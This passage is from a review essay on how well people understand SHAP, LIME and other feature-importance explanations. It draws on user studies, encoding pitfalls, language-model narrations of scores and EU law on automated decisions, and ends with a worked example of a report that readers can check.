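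The two groups understood the charts about equally well on average, but SHAP users did worse on a home that the model had classified with less confidence. The scale also misled some of them because it differed between charts, so a small contribution could have a long bar. Participants judged their own understanding poorly. Of the 20 who said which of two homes was harder to answer questions about, 15 named the first, but none of these 15 answered the questions about the second correctly.

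People can also miss a pattern that is in the chart. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted an error in income data by replacing the ages of a tenth of the people who earned over 50,000 dollars with the average age, 38. Crowd workers then used scatter plots of 1,000 cases to decide whether a model's training data contained this error. The workers, in four groups of 20, each practised on 15 models with feedback and then judged 15 more without it. The researchers also trained a machine-learning program to do the task with the same kinds of information.

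| Information | Correct answers, workers | Correct answers, program |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 67.4% | 100% |
| Curves of an additive model | 64.4% | 100% |
| LIME values | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | 67.3% |

The workers did significantly better with SHAP values or an additive model than with LIME or predictions alone. But they still answered about a third of the questions incorrectly, even though the program's perfect score shows that the SHAP values contained everything needed to detect the error. The scatter plots also showed much more than a global ranking, which has only one number for age.

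### Reading the chart correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion

Sometimes the chart doesn't contain the answer to the reader's question. In another experiment, Chen, Johnson and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a prediction would rise if one feature increased. A positive SHAP value doesn't imply that it would, as Kumar and colleagues had pointed out. Workers who saw SHAP values answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for those who saw no explanation, a difference that was not significant. Workers who saw LIME values answered 69% correctly.

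The program's results suggest that more practice with SHAP charts would hardly have helped the workers. After 1,000 training examples, the program was correct 65% of the time with SHAP values and 60% without any explanation. The workers needed to know that SHAP values don't answer this question.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 crowd workers bar charts for two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model had been trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The workers had to pick the more accurate model, a task the charts didn't suit. Some workers saw SHAP values, and a control group saw bars of random length.

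Workers with SHAP values chose correctly 61.6% of the time, and those with random bars 54.8%. The random bars contained no information, but the workers could also see each model's error on the listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in 50% of the comparisons in one version of the data and 60% in the other. Workers with random bars scored almost exactly the same, at 49.5% and 60.2%. Workers with SHAP values scored 52.6% and 69.5%, so their advantage came mostly from the second version. Comparing the models' errors on a large test set is a better way to find the more accurate one. Bordt and colleagues advise more generally that if a statistic already measures the property of interest, one should use it rather than infer the property from an explanation.

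Professionals can overlook assumptions too. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, 11 data scientists used SHAP and additive models to explore models and suggest what might be wrong with the data. According to Chen, Johnson and colleagues, four mentioned an error with missing values like the one above, and three mentioned redundant features, which can split importance between them. The other eight may have noticed the redundancy without mentioning it. Everyone used the tools, so we can't tell from the study how much the tools helped.

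Readers also need to know what each score measures to choose between scores that disagree. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners from industry and science had to choose between explanation methods. The practitioners mostly relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the result matched their intuition.

Someone who accepts only rankings that match her intuition can't learn from them that her intuition is wrong. *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation* (Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which six experts predicted how a model of homicides would rank its features. The agreement between their rankings and those from six software tools was about 48%. The paper also proposes a way to merge the experts' rankings with the computed ones. A merged ranking may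 be easier to accept, but it is no longer independent evidence about the experts' beliefs.

Some tools shuffle features and others retrain the model, and even researchers can lose track of which a tool does. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues describe SHAP as retraining the model on subsets of the features, but the version for tree-based models that they used works with the existing trees.

### Assumptions that readers can't check

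In the interviews by Rizzi and colleagues, the four specialists who knew machine learning were more cautious than the others about recommending a course of action. They repeatedly pointed out that a correlation isn't a cause, and one of them refused to make some recommendations for this reason. They wanted more data or a randomised trial. Participants also asked for the model's accuracy and for confidence intervals, which the plots didn't include.

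Kim and colleagues note that global rankings usually list the sizes of the scores without their uncertainty or fidelity. Correlated features can distort permutation importance, but readers can't tell whether this happened in a particular chart unless the analyst reports the correlations.

Readers may also not know how the analyst prepared the data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary choices, such as grouping ages into ranges or recoding race, can change the importance that SHAP assigns to a feature in a single prediction. They warn that somebody could make such choices deliberately to hide discrimination.

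A feature's global score can depend on how it is encoded. Suppose a model predicts 2,000 more rentals a day in summer and autumn than in winter and spring, and the four seasons are equally common. If season is a single feature, its SHAP value is always 1,000 or −1,000, so its mean absolute SHAP is 1,000. Many analysts instead use one yes-or-no column per season. If the model adds 2,000 for the summer column and 2,000 for the autumn column, each has a mean absolute SHAP of 750 with marginal filling, and the other two columns have zero. A temperature feature that scores 900 would rank below the single season feature but above all four season columns, although the model's predictions are identical in both cases.

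### Whether training helps

None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive training, so they provide only indirect evidence that people need training to work with explanations. The best evidence is about people misreading the chart. Jalali and colleagues found that more experienced people scored higher with SHAP, but less experienced people did better with LIME and often spent longer on the questions. All the crowd workers who looked for the planted error practised first, so we can't tell from that experiment what effect the practice had.

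Better examples may also help. Jalali and colleagues showed their participants additional homes, including ones the model had misclassified. The number who correctly identified both the true class and the model's prediction for a test home rose from 11 to 27 out of 46. But the participants were answering the same questions about the same test homes a second time, which may explain part of the improvement.

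The evidence that training makes people aware of assumptions is weaker. It comes mainly from the four cautious specialists, who differed from the other four in more than their training, and their caution didn't clearly lead to better decisions. When an analyst leaves out correlations or error margins, training can only help readers notice that they are missing.

### Putting the scores into words

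Recent work tries to make SHAP values easier to understand by having a language model describe them. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) asked users to rate, on a five-point scale, how understandable SHAP charts were alone, with generic text, and with text adapted to the context. The adapted text helped laypeople most, while experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text because they could read the charts directly.

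*NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical predictions, produces similar texts. The texts scored 0.807 overall on criteria meant to reflect what people need from an explanation, compared with 0.558 for plain SHAP values. The gap was larger for sensemaking (0.793 compared with 0.270). The texts also covered about 94% of the SHAP values by size.

A text with high coverage reflects the SHAP values well, including any problems with them. If SHAP with conditional filling assigns importance to a feature that the model doesn't use, an accurate description of the values will do the same. A fluent text may even make the mistake harder to notice than a bar chart would, though neither study tested this. Ratings of clarity can't show whether readers have been misled, since the participants in Jalali and colleagues' study judged their own understanding badly. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*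 (2026) calls the evaluation of such texts a central challenge. In some of the work it reviews, another language model grades the texts.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an interface for studying the internal parts of language models and tests how well users understand it. Eighteen computer science students answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the interface's three pages. Students with more experience of language models tended to score higher, but the correlation of 0.30 was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The paper interprets this as a sign that the interface helps novices keep up. But with only 18 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may matter a lot.

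### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, such as refusals of credit. When it permits such a decision, the affected person can generally demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in the regulation's preamble, so legal scholars have long disputed whether it exists.

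In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the right to information about automated decisions in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused somebody a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

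In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, produced by common methods such as SHAP, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on whether the explanations complied with the regulation were mixed, and depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

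These rights concern individual decisions, as does the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions based on high-risk systems. A global importance score doesn't explain an individual decision. Income may be the most important feature across all of a lender's applicants, even though a particular applicant who was refused would have been accepted with 5,000 euros more in savings.

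Global scores are more useful to people who oversee the model. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever et al., 2023) distinguishes customers, who want to know why they got a particular result, from developers and regulators, who need to understand the whole model. It also cites a study in which financial supervisors considered every type of information about a model relevant, while banks considered only some relevant. Supervisors probably have the training that Bordt and colleagues call for, but they still depend on what the bank reports.

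### A report that readers can check

To check a score, a trained reader needs to know the question it is meant to answer, the exact version of the method, the correlations between the features, how well the model fits, and how uncertain the score is. The data scientist with the bicycle data can name her two methods and her forest's accuracy, but nobody can tell which of her two rankings is relevant until she also writes down her question.

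The example with three features shows what a complete report could look like. Suppose the features are readings from three sensors, two of which are next to each other, and the operator wants to save money by removing one. An analyst trains a linear regression on 1,000 rows and tests it on another 1,000. If her estimates happen to equal the true values, she can report the following.

| Item | Entry |
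|---|---|
| Question | How much does the prediction error rise if we remove a sensor and retrain the model? |
| Features | Three numerical readings, each scaled to a variance of 1 |
| Method | Refit importance with squared error on the test rows, using the same type of regression without the sensor |
| Correlations | 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, 0 between $X_3$ and either of them |
| Model's fit | Error of 1.00 on the test rows, 82.8% of the variation explained, all three coefficients equal to 1 |
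| Score of $X_1$ | 0.19 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.25) |
| Score of $X_2$ | 0.19 (0.13 to 0.25) |
| Score of $X_3$ | 1.00 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| Score of $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 3.80 (3.39 to 4.21) |
| Uncertainty included | Finite test set; retraining on new data would add very little |

A reader can check the scores against the other entries. In a well-fitting linear regression, a feature's refit importance is approximately its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. This gives 0.19 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_3$, which matches the reported scores. A reported score of 0.60 for $X_1$ would suggest an error, such as a poorly retrained model.

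The entry for the model's fit is harder to judge, because the reader can't tell whether the unexplained 17.2% is noise or a pattern that a straight line misses. The analyst could add the error of a more flexible model. If that error were clearly below 1.00, the regression would be missing a pattern and the scores might change.

The last entry depends on the method. If the analyst had reported permutation importance, retraining on new data would by itself have given $X_1$'s score of 2 a standard deviation of about 0.3.

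The operator can also see from the correlation and the joint score that removing both neighbouring sensors is risky, even though each has a low score on its own.
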